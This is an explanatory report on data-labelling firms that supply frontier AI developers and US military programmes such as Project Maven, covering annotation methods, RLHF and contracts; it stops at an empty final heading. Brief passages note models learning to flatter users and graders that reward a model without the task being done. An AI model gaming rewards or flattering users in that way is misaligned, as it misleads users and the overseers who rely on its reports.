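# Private data-labelling firms as suppliers to governments and frontier AI developers

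## What data-labelling firms do, and when a supplier is critical

Data labelling, or annotation, means adding human judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A labeller might draw a box around a vehicle in a satellite image or choose between two answers from a chatbot. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who in 2024 directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses imagery from satellites and aircraft, told reporters that a person identifies the object and then "informs the model" in a form it can use. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) compared the task to web puzzles that ask visitors to pick out the squares showing a motorcycle.

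Labelling firms recruit and manage annotators and sell the labels they produce, usually along with the firms' own software. Many of their largest customers are frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose models. A few labelling firms also work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys labels for Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. Each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on labelling, according to Hovde's *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025). In 2024, NGA was preparing to buy more than $700 million worth of labels, probably over several years, according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling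 effort* (2024).

### From satellite image to training example

Military programmes publish little detail about their labelling procedures. The nearest public equivalent is xView, a collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, which staff from NGA, a Pentagon technology unit and the satellite company DigitalGlobe built. The paper *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes each step of the labelling.

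The team began by choosing 60 object classes, most of them grouped under seven broader parent classes. For example, "excavator" sits under "engineering vehicle" and "oil tanker" under "maritime vessel". The finished model can find only objects that belong to one of the 60 classes. Anything else counts as background, even if it matters to an analyst.

The images came from the WorldView-3 satellite, at a resolution where one pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground. The team looked up the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and similar places, checked by eye that the right sorts of object were there, and drew an outline around each area. They then laid a one-kilometre grid over each outlined area and cut out every square that touched it. Each square, or chip, is about 3,000 pixels on a side. The chips are small so that a worker can concentrate on one and a manager can tick it off class by class.

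An annotator opened the chip in a mapping program and drew a tight rectangle around every object in one general category, such as trucks. Annotators labelled an object with a finer class, such as "pickup truck" or "cargo truck", when they were sure of it, and with the parent category otherwise. They skipped objects that were less than about a fifth visible. Each building in a dense block was supposed to get its own box, though Lam and colleagues admit that workers sometimes boxed a cluster as one. All the annotators worked at a single facility, trained on examples of right and wrong labels, and could message the dataset team with questions such as what separates a "facility" from a "building". Settling such questions the same way for every annotator is a good part of what a labelling firm is paid for.

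Review had three layers. Annotators took turns checking one another's boxes. Supervisors looked for duplicates, boxes that ran off the chip and chips with objects missing. Experts, some of them professional imagery analysts, then labelled six chips from each batch themselves and compared the annotators' labels with their own. An annotator's box matched an expert's if their intersection over union, the area they shared divided by the total area they covered, was at least 0.5. To pass, a batch needed a recall of 0.95 (annotators had found 95% of the experts' objects) and a precision of 0.75 (three quarters of the annotators' boxes matched an expert's). The team apparently set the recall threshold higher because it considered missed objects worse than spurious boxes.

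That matching rule is strict for small objects. The smallest objects in xView are about 3 metres long, or ten pixels. If an annotator's ten-by-ten-pixel box sits four pixels to one side of the expert's, the boxes share 60 pixels and together cover 140. The ratio is 0.43, so the label fails even though the box is only 1.2 metres off on the ground. But the sample was small, with only six chips from each of four batches, out of roughly 1,400 chips.

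Failed batches went back for correction. The team then delivered a set of images with a file of classes and box coordinates. About 59% of the set was for training, and the rest was held back for testing. Engineers cut the images into smaller pieces and trained a detector on them. Even with many labels, a model can perform poorly on some classes. The detector did well on passenger planes but scored below 1% on pickup trucks by the standard measure, despite more than a thousand labelled examples of them.

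The fullest public figures on how much review changes labels come from a university project on building damage after hurricanes and other disasters. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) tracks 74,128 labels through a first annotation, a check by one reviewer and a final committee. In satellite images with the same 30-centimetre pixels as xView, the committee's labels differed from the first annotation in 37% of cases and from the reviewer's version in 21%. In drone images, with pixels of about 3 centimetres, they differed from the reviewer's version in 7%. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), which covers satellite labels from the same project, counts image tiles instead of labels. Reviewers edited 39% of 10,493 tiles and sent 2.3% back to be redone.

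Those numbers probably overstate how often a commercial firm would mislabel images. Of the 187 annotators, 172 were high-school students earning community-service hours, and a firm's trained staff ought to do better. A committee's decision to change a damage grade also doesn't prove that the first grade was wrong. But the steep rise from drone to satellite images is harder to explain by the annotators' age, and satellite images are a large part of what NGA needs labelled.

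### Measuring agreement

Most labelling jobs have no answer key for most items, so buyers also check whether annotators agree with one another. The raw percentage of agreement overstates how reliable the annotators are. If nearly every image has no vehicle in it, two people who click "no vehicle" without looking will agree almost every time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement that chance alone would produce,

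κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Two annotators label the same 1,000 images. Each marks 100 as "vehicle", and they agree on 900, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. By chance, both would say "vehicle" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images and "no vehicle" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. Kappa is lower because both annotators marked "vehicle" on only 50 of the 150 images where at least one did.

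The threshold for an acceptable kappa is a matter of convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. An older scale, common in medicine, would rate 0.44 as "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses that scale to compare doctors' readings of shoulder injuries, but describes the bands as arbitrary. Percentage agreement and kappa do differ in practice. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models stood in for human annotators. They agreed most of the time on one category, but only because nearly every answer was "no". Across all categories, kappa averaged 0.118.

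Kappa measures only the agreement between annotators. Two annotators who both label a fuel tank as a grain silo agree perfectly, so a careful buyer also wants test items labelled by experts to check accuracy.

### What the firms sell now

Data-labelling firms still sell images with boxes drawn around objects, but frontier developers mostly buy other kinds of data. The simplest is a written demonstration, in which an expert writes the answer that the model should have given and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Another is a preference choice, in which an annotator reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers use these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people preferred.

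A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, for scoring a model's work. The usual method, described in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight, and add the results. A rubric for a medical answer might give the most weight to naming the right drug, give less to the dose schedule, and deduct points for a dangerous omission. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each question had 7 to 20 criteria.

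A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workplace or piece of software in which a model attempts tasks and is scored automatically. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for given dates. Several interviewees said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. The price partly reflects the care needed to design one. A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, and a poorly designed grader can reward it without the task being done.

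Evaluations use much the same materials to measure a model instead of training it. Professionals increasingly do this work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes doctors, lawyers and finance staff on contracts of three months or longer, who design tasks, write reference solutions and sometimes grade the results.

### The main firms

Scale AI, founded in San Francisco in 2016, began by labelling images and text. It sells to AI developers and the US government, and Meta has owned 49% of it since June 2025. Surge AI, founded in 2020, grew by selling high-quality language data, without outside investors, and was probably larger than Scale by 2025. Mercor started out in automated recruiting and now hires professionals to train and test models. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims a network of more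 than five million experts and announces a valuation of $20 billion. Turing sells expert-made data and copies of websites for models to practise on. Handshake draws on a network of PhDs and other specialists.

Appen, an Australian company founded in 1996, is one of the oldest data-labelling firms and has more than a million contractors. Sama built its annotation workforce in East Africa. Enabled Intelligence, in Virginia, specialises in labelling data for US defence and intelligence agencies, and its annotators may need security clearances.

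### Four tests of a critical supplier

A supplier is critical if its loss or compromise would seriously harm a programme before a replacement could be working. The damage from losing a firm depends on how much it supplies and how long it would take to replace. A compromised firm may still deliver on time, so it also matters what secrets the firm holds and how much harm would result if its work were wrong.

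Share of supply is the part of a buyer's labels that comes from one firm. Published figures mostly give the reverse, the part of a firm's revenue that comes from its buyers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays financial documents seen by The Information. This shows that Mercor depends heavily on the developers, but gives very little evidence of how much they depend on Mercor. An overall share can also hide dependence in a narrow area, since a firm might provide 5% of a developer's data but all of its radiology rubrics.

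How critical a supplier is also depends on how long it would take to replace. The buyer normally keeps the labels already delivered, so losing the firm interrupts only the supply of new ones. A successor has to find annotators, train them on the guidelines and get their work up to the pass mark. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is. For ordinary commercial work the delay may be short. When Google decided to leave Scale in 2025, two sources told Reuters that the structure of labelling contracts would let Google move quickly (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025). Replacing a firm that labels secret imagery can take longer, because new annotators cannot start without a clearance.

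Labelling firms can learn a lot of confidential information about their customers. Customers often give them proprietary data and prototype products, Reuters reported, and rivals of Meta feared that its stake in Scale would expose their research plans. Hovde writes that in close partnerships, the supplier learns which abilities a developer is trying to improve. A list of object classes for military imagery would presumably reveal just as much about what an agency is looking for. Even if a customer switches to another firm, the old one keeps what it has learned.

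Finally, how critical a supplier is depends on the harm done if its work is wrong. Whitworth's example was the distinction between combatants and non-combatants, which the laws of war require and which he called one of the hardest things in targeting. Models learn to draw that distinction from labels, and an error in the labels, whether accidental or planted by an adversary, may not show until the model is in use. Faulty evaluations do less visible harm, because people end up comparing models partly on broken questions. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, after a check of 138 of them found real faults in 59.4%.

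### The case that suppliers are easy to replace

A serious argument against calling labelling firms critical, at least to AI developers, is that developers have repeatedly cut and switched them without lasting harm. Palazzolo of The Information writes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that firms such as Scale and Turing have been important but are "not absolutely crucial", and that customers have pulled back their spending from time to time.

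On 20 January 2024, Google told Appen without warning that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million revenue the year before, so Appen lost about 30% of its revenue on two months' notice (*Customer update and FY23 preliminary results*, Appen, 2024). Google evidently thought two months was enough to wind down the work. OpenAI also decided to phase out its work with Scale. According to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), a spokesperson said that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had wanted more specialised expertise than Scale could offer.

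Developers also try to avoid depending too much on any single firm. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably hoping to make environments a commodity, and that OpenAI is building an in-house team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Some of the work may soon no longer need people. *Rubrics as Rewards* used language models to write rubrics from reference answers, although Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that humans still wrote most of the rubrics in use.

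This is good evidence that a rich commercial buyer can change labelling firms. It is weaker evidence that switching did no harm, since no one outside the developers has compared their models from before and after, and a developer's spokesperson has an incentive to play down the importance of a supplier it is dropping. Almost all of the evidence also comes from buyers who chose when to leave. OpenAI, for example, had been winding down its work with Scale for months before Meta bought its stake in the company.

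## 2017 to 2022: Project Maven and the first military labelling contracts

In 2018 Google, the best-known company working on the Pentagon's Project Maven, decided to leave less than a year after joining. The project continued, and within a few years Scale AI was one of its suppliers.

### More video than analysts could watch

By 2017 American drones were recording so much video that it overwhelmed the military's analysts, according to Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017). The Department of Defense referred to millions of hours of footage. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, told an intelligence conference that year that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, Trajectory Magazine reported in *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

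Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to start with video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State. The software was to detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. The team's first task was to "organize a data-labeling effort" and build or buy algorithms. It also had to find enough computing power and fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints.

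Work's order suggests that the team had no finished collection of labelled imagery to train on, although he did not write that the Pentagon lacked one. Public image collections of the time were little help because they consisted mostly of photographs taken from the ground. A model trained only on side views of trucks learns to recognise them by their wheels, doors and windscreens, but images taken from a drone mostly show their roofs. xView, a public collection of satellite images, did not come out until 2018.

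Maven began with a team of six, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By July 2017 the team had chosen 38 classes of object, mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. By December, annotators had labelled 150,000 images by hand, the team expected to reach a million in January, and analysts were already using the first software against the Islamic State. Six people could not have labelled images that quickly, so Maven depended on outside labour almost from the start.

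### What the first annotators knew

Some of that labour came through Google, which had a Maven contract to develop software for sorting drone video. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower ran a website where people around the world signed up for small paid tasks. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large area at once and shows each vehicle as only a few pixels. Crowd workers marked buildings, trees and other objects in the images. Results improved over the following month as engineers wrote better guidelines for the workers.

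The workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed this to The Intercept in September 2018 and said it was normal. Customers could choose to identify themselves, but most stayed anonymous. A former worker said tasks usually came with a reason, such as helping machines recognise a product, but not the name of the company that would get the data. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, objected that workers should have a right to know, especially when the work is morally or politically controversial.

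Annotators who are not told the client's name still see the images. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. The Intercept did not report where the people who labelled Maven's images lived, and the images may not have been sensitive. Still, a buyer that sends work to an open platform has little control over who sees it. That risk is tolerable for ordinary commercial photographs, but it is a good reason to pay more for annotators with security clearances, as NGA later did, when the images reveal what the Pentagon wants to find.

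The arrangement also put two companies between the Pentagon and the people labelling its data. Google held the contract, chose the labelling firm and wrote the instructions. When The Intercept asked Google whether crowd workers were still contributing to Maven, a spokesperson referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer.

### Google's employees object

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's part in Maven, according to AI Business (2019). They objected to the use of Google's image recognition to improve the targeting of drone strikes. Several employees resigned. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but internal documents obtained by The Intercept showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. Google then announced that it would finish the initial phase and not renew the contract. It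 also published ethical principles for its use of AI but did not promise to give up all military work.

Google could afford to refuse. Even $250 million was small next to its yearly revenue of more than $100 billion, and upsetting its engineers, who could easily find other jobs, might have cost it more. A labelling firm is in a weaker position because one large government contract can make up much of its income. Its crowd workers also have nothing to protest about if they do not know who the customer is. Pleskow said he was unaware of any discontent among Figure Eight's workers, even after the news about Maven came out.

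Maven continued after Google's refusal. The programme received $221 million for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon asked for $250 million for the following year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD* describes ECS Federal, a technology contractor, as Maven's primary support contractor. ECS stayed on and brought in other companies. Google also worked to the end of the phase it had agreed to, which made it much easier to replace than if it had stopped immediately.

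Google's departure is only a rough guide to the effect of losing a labelling firm, because Google mainly supplied algorithms and outsourced the labelling. No one has published an estimate of how long its exit delayed Maven, if at all. The episode does show that a supplier's staff can end a military contract for reasons unrelated to price or quality, and that they have the most leverage when the contract is due for renewal.

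### Scale AI enters through the Army

In September 2020 the US Army awarded Scale AI a fixed-price contract worth $90.9 million to research ways of producing "high-quality annotated datasets" for the Pentagon. It appears to have been Scale's first large defence contract. The Army bought the work through a standing invitation for scientific proposals and did not specify in detail how many labels Scale should produce. HigherGov's entry for the contract, *W911QX20C0051*, reproduces the official announcement, which mentions one bid.

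A single bid is weak evidence that no other firm could do the job, because agencies often judge research proposals of this kind on their own merits rather than against each other. The market also looks more crowded by 2025, when the Army sought proposals for a similar contract and received 11 bids (Jamison, 2025). Scale won that contract too, for $99.5 million through August 2030.

The Army initially committed $16.5 million to the 2020 contract. By the time the work ended in September 2024, it had committed $105.6 million out of a possible $110.2 million, or about $27 million a year. HigherGov estimates that the contract supported the equivalent of 152 full-time workers.

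It is likely but unproven that this money paid for Maven's labels. The announcement does not mention Maven, but the contract was awarded by the Army Research Laboratory. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how the laboratory, among other bodies, oversaw Maven's contracts. The contract's number also begins with the same purchasing-office code as several known Maven contracts.

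There is more direct evidence that Scale worked on Maven as a subcontractor. *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (Poulson, 2022) lists Scale and CrowdAI, which also worked on image recognition, among more than 20 subcontractors on an ECS Federal contract code-named KUBERA. Microsoft, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business were also on the list. KUBERA covered much more than drone video, including facial recognition, captured enemy documents and radar images. Scale was therefore part of Maven by March 2022 at the latest. Its role probably began around the time of the Army contract in late 2020, but the list does not show when each firm joined or how much it received.

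According to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, the Pentagon has since removed public records of roughly $200 million in contracts with ECS Federal, including a $142 million Maven contract for drone and satellite surveillance. Because most subcontracts are not public and the records of some main contracts have been deleted, an outsider cannot work out what share of Maven's labels came from Scale in these years. That share would be the most useful figure for judging whether Scale was a critical supplier.

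### The agreement with a $249 million ceiling

Scale AI announced in January 2022 that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had selected it under an agreement with a ceiling of $249 million. The press treated this as a very large win for one company, and FedScoop's *Scale AI awarded $250M contract by Department of Defense* called it the start-up's largest federal contract to date. The figure has been associated with Scale ever since.

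Scale was one of 79 companies on the agreement. Pomerleau (2022), in *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies*, reported that each award was worth up to $15 million. The centre, known as the JAIC, counted 44 small businesses and 35 large ones. Other companies, such as the consulting firm LMI, announced the same $249 million total as Scale had, as Leishman (2022) reported in *LMI to Support Defense AI Development Under $249M Test & Evaluation BPA*. Seventy-nine awards of $15 million would come to almost $1.2 billion, so the $249 million was probably a limit on orders from all the companies together.

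The agreement was also mainly about testing. Companies could offer tools and services for checking whether AI systems worked, in 14 categories, one of which was creating or curating datasets. Labels matter for testing, but the agreement did not set up a steady supply of training data.

It was a blanket purchase agreement, which sets terms in advance so that agencies can order quickly but doesn't commit the government to buy anything. By April 2025 the Pentagon had ordered nothing from Scale under it, according to HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*. The table compares the agreement with the Army contract.

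| | Army contract, 2020 | Testing agreement, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Scale alone | Scale and 78 others |
| Purpose | Research on annotated datasets | Testing and evaluating AI |
| Most that could be spent | $110.2 million | $249 million, probably shared |
| Committed to Scale | $105.6 million | $0 by April 2025 |

Sacra's *Scale's $249 million DoD Contract* describes the 2022 agreement as a sign that Scale was becoming "defense infrastructure, not just a labeling vendor". The agreement did give Scale a quick route to new government customers. But the Army contract is much better evidence that the Pentagon depended on Scale, since the Pentagon spent nearly the full amount allowed under that contract and apparently nothing under the larger 2022 agreement.

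### Maven moves to NGA

The Pentagon transferred much of Maven to NGA in 2022. The agency's own imagery analysts could judge whether a label was right, and it permanently needed the results. The Pentagon's new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the JAIC, kept some responsibility for running the programme.

Scale opened an office in St. Louis in August 2022. NGA has a large site in the city, and Sacra interpreted the move as an attempt to get closer to defence customers and people with imagery experience. A local office makes cleared work more practical, because annotators who handle secret images generally have to work in approved buildings, but it does not show that Scale had any particular contract.

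When the Pentagon sought consultants to help move Maven within the department, officials described the difficulty as shifting a "startup-like program into a large, complex organization without degrading customer delivery", Bloomberg Government reported. Maven still relied on Scale after changing owners. In July 2024, about two months before the Army contract finished, NGA gave Scale a one-year, $24 million contract for Maven labels, listed in NGA's *Contract Announcements*. NGA called it a "bridge" contract, the usual term for a stopgap that keeps the current supplier working while an agency arranges a longer contract.

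The yearly amount was close to what the Army had been paying, though this could be a coincidence because the Army contract may have covered other work. But NGA still wanted another full year of labels from Scale four years after the firm's first large defence contract and two years after NGA took over Maven. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* describes Sequoia, the long-term replacement, which runs for up to seven years.

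### Why military labels go out of date

Labelled data can become outdated even though correct labels stay correct. A box that an annotator drew around a truck in 2017 still contains a truck, but the conditions in which the model has to work change, and the set of labels may no longer cover them well.

A detector learns which patterns of pixels tend to go with which labels. Some of these patterns belong to the object, such as the shape of a truck's cab, and others to its surroundings, such as a dark rectangle on pale sand. Ordinary training does not force the model to rely on the cab and ignore the sand, so part of what it learns from desert images stops being useful in a forest or a snowfield.

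Suppose a detector finds 90% of trucks on bare ground but only 50% in snow. In a region where a tenth of the trucks are in snow, it finds 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86% of them. In a winter campaign where four fifths are in snow, the same model, trained on the same labels, finds 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%. A buyer who had tested it only in the first region would have no warning of the drop.

New sensors change the images even more. A seven-metre truck is about 230 pixels long in drone images with 3-centimetre pixels, and about 23 in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels. In radar images it may not look like a truck at all. Radar records microwave echoes, so metal edges and corners show up as bright spots, and there is no colour. Labels from ordinary photographs are of limited use for radar, and annotators need separate training to read the images. Each combination of sensor and task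 may need its own labels. ECS, the company behind ECS Federal, advertises that it has fielded hundreds of algorithms for Maven, covering drone video, wide-area imagery, radar and commercial satellites.

Adding a new kind of vehicle is laborious. Maven's first 38 classes suited a war against the Islamic State, which had few of the air-defence systems and warships of a large national military. If analysts later want the software to find a certain missile launcher, annotators have to label examples of it. They should also go back through the old images, because any launcher without a box counts as background and trains the model to ignore launchers of that type.

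Camouflage poses a different problem because the enemy adapts on purpose. An army that loses vehicles to drones will cover the remaining ones with nets, move them under trees or set out decoys. A detector that works well therefore gives the other side a reason to change how its equipment looks. Commercial labelling has little comparable, since pedestrians, for example, do not try to hide from self-driving cars.

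Keeping a model current is therefore a cycle. Engineers collect recent images from the place where the model is in use, and annotators label a sample. The engineers compare the model's output with those labels to see where it fails, order more labels for the weak spots, retrain the model and test it again. A labelling firm that already knows the guidelines and has trained annotators can start on the next batch at once, which makes it hard to replace.

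Labelling firms have an interest in this argument. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, said when the 2022 agreement was announced that AI is "not a one-and-done technology". He was talking about testing, but the point also helps firms that sell labels by the year. Buyers can reduce the number of new labels they need by adjusting the old model with a small set of fresh examples, altering existing images to imitate fog or snow, or generating artificial images. They still need some real, recently labelled images to check whether the artificial snow looks enough like real snow.

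### Maven compared with human analysts

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from February 2024, when Bloomberg reported on its use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Human analysts there correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

A shortage of labelled winter images would produce a fall of that size, but the fall does not prove there was a shortage, because snow also hides parts of a vehicle, which more labelling cannot fix. The figures also cover only tanks, and do not include how often the software mistook something else for a tank. Even a 60% rate of correct identifications might have been useful for Maven's original purpose, because analysts could not watch most of the video and would have missed any tanks in the unwatched footage.

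Maven has changed a good deal since then, so these numbers are not a reliable description of the system in 2026. Most of the figures published later measure speed. Accounts of the programme credit its image recognition with raising the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to about 1,000, and the addition of language models with raising it to 5,000. A faster system is not necessarily more accurate, and at 5,000 targets a day people have less time to catch mistakes caused by bad labels. Independent figures may also become rarer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons systems.

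## 2022 to early 2025: The same firms train chatbots and supply the military

Scale AI's early defence work mostly involved labelled images. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI developers began spending heavily on people who could write and judge text, and Scale and Surge AI became the two main suppliers. Scale soon sold language-model software to the US military as well. By early 2025 it was also testing language models for both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

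### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model that Meta had trained this way. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model correctly added George W. Bush, then kept going with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. RLHF helped turn models like this into chatbots.

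OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes each stage. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They first wrote demonstrations, which OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate. This stage covered about 13,000 prompts.

For the next stage, which covered about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that produces a score instead of text. If r is the score, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would choose the preferred answer is

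P = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the preferred answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the reward model assigns it a probability of σ(1), or 73%, of being chosen, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the gap would be −1, the probability 27% and the loss 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap in scores, so scores of 5 and 4 have the same effect as scores of 1 and 0.

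Careless choices do disproportionate damage. Each pair shifts the scores with a weight of one minus the estimated probability of the annotator's choice. In this example, the weight is 0.27 if the annotator agrees with the reward model and 0.73 if the annotator disagrees. When the reward model is already right, a mistaken choice therefore shifts the scores almost three times as much as a correct one.

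Finally, OpenAI trained the language model against the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that score well but are not good.

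The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. By this measure, human work on a few tens of thousands of prompts improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did, which explains why developers were willing to pay for it. According to Lambert, even a small contract with a labelling firm costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks.

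### What a labelling firm learns about its customer

Annotators need to know what the developer wants to choose between two answers consistently. They generally get detailed instructions on which styles and values to favour, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), and developers do not always publish the decisions behind them. The instructions might cover how long an answer should be and when the model should refuse a request, and a competitor would learn a good deal about the next product from reading them.

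Annotators also see models before the public does. The stages of RLHF can repeat. Contractors compare answers from the newest version, and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices and uses it to improve the language model. Contractors then compare the improved model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from early versions and some from models already trained with RLHF. A labelling firm that works on several rounds can see where a model is improving and where it is stuck.

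For a 2026 feature, which appeared in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their models still fail, so labelling firms ask workers to write "stumpers", requests that defeat the model. Together, the successful stumpers show what the customer's model cannot yet do. One retail specialist tried to stump models by asking them to build dashboards for managing stock.

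Workers understand little of this. Projects have code names, managers call the buyer "the client", and workers who discover the buyer's identity aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. But at least one manager has to know, and may be running similar projects for two competitors. A confidentiality agreement can keep that manager from handing over documents, but the manager still knows which kinds of task each competitor is buying. Worries about what these firms know help explain why developers left Scale after its deal with Meta, and why the theft of data from Mercor in March 2026 alarmed Mercor's customers.

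### From cheap labels to experts

In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then a young recruiting company, to find 1,200 software engineers to help teach its customers' chatbots to code. The engineers later complained about missed pay, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to sell directly to AI developers, according to Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025). By September 2025 Mercor was earning at a rate of $500 million a year.

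Developers wanted experts because asking people to choose the better of two answers had proved a crude way to train models. Models learned tricks such as telling users they had made an excellent point. Even when professionals judged the answers, models often learned only to sound more expert. Programming was easier to teach because a computer can run the code to test whether it works. Developers wanted a similar check for law, finance and medicine, so they paid professionals to write rubrics for grading answers.

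Rubrics take a lot of work to write. In a medical benchmark that OpenAI released, the question about an unresponsive neighbour has 19 criteria, including advice to check for a pulse and find a defibrillator, and the whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that a single one can easily take 10 hours, and industry sources said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands for one training run. At 10 hours each, an order of 50,000 rubrics would keep about 250 people busy full-time for a year.

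Building reinforcement-learning environments also requires engineers. 硅星人 gives the example of a boss who tells a model only that he wants to meet someone in Shanghai next week. The supplier has to build the company's email, calendar and booking systems and hide in them the clues the model needs. It must also reset everything between attempts and keep thousands of simultaneous attempts separate. If the model takes an unexpected route, the software still has to respond as a real company's would. Many suppliers instead deliver a fixed recording of one correct route, which is much easier to make but gives the model no chance to try another.

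Suppliers became harder to replace in fields where experts were scarce or where the developer had helped design the dataset. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that suppliers sell some datasets to several buyers and design others with a developer for its exclusive use. A developer that loses its partner on a joint dataset also loses the people who know why each criterion was included. Substitutes are also getting harder to find. Mahapatra said that a good Python programmer is no longer enough, because Mercor now needs people who have connected different tools inside a customer-management system.

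In other fields, suppliers became easier to replace. Lambert writes that stronger models now write most demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies get comparable results when AI judges make the preference choices, but frontier developers still pay for human choices and regard them as a competitive advantage. A company that already has access to suitable workers can also enter the market quickly. Handshake had run a student job site for a decade before it began selling training data in early 2025. By November the new business was larger than the old one, with annualized revenue of $150 million.

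Buyers have also become more demanding. 硅星人 reports that developers now run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset to see whether it helped, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

Mercor, a recruiter with no background in labelling, became a serious rival to its own customer in less than two years, which supports the view that labelling firms are replaceable. But Mercor already had a way to find large numbers of engineers. A developer that needs specialists in a rare disease may have only a few suppliers to choose from, and those may all be recruiting the same people.

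### Donovan and the Pentagon's language-model tests

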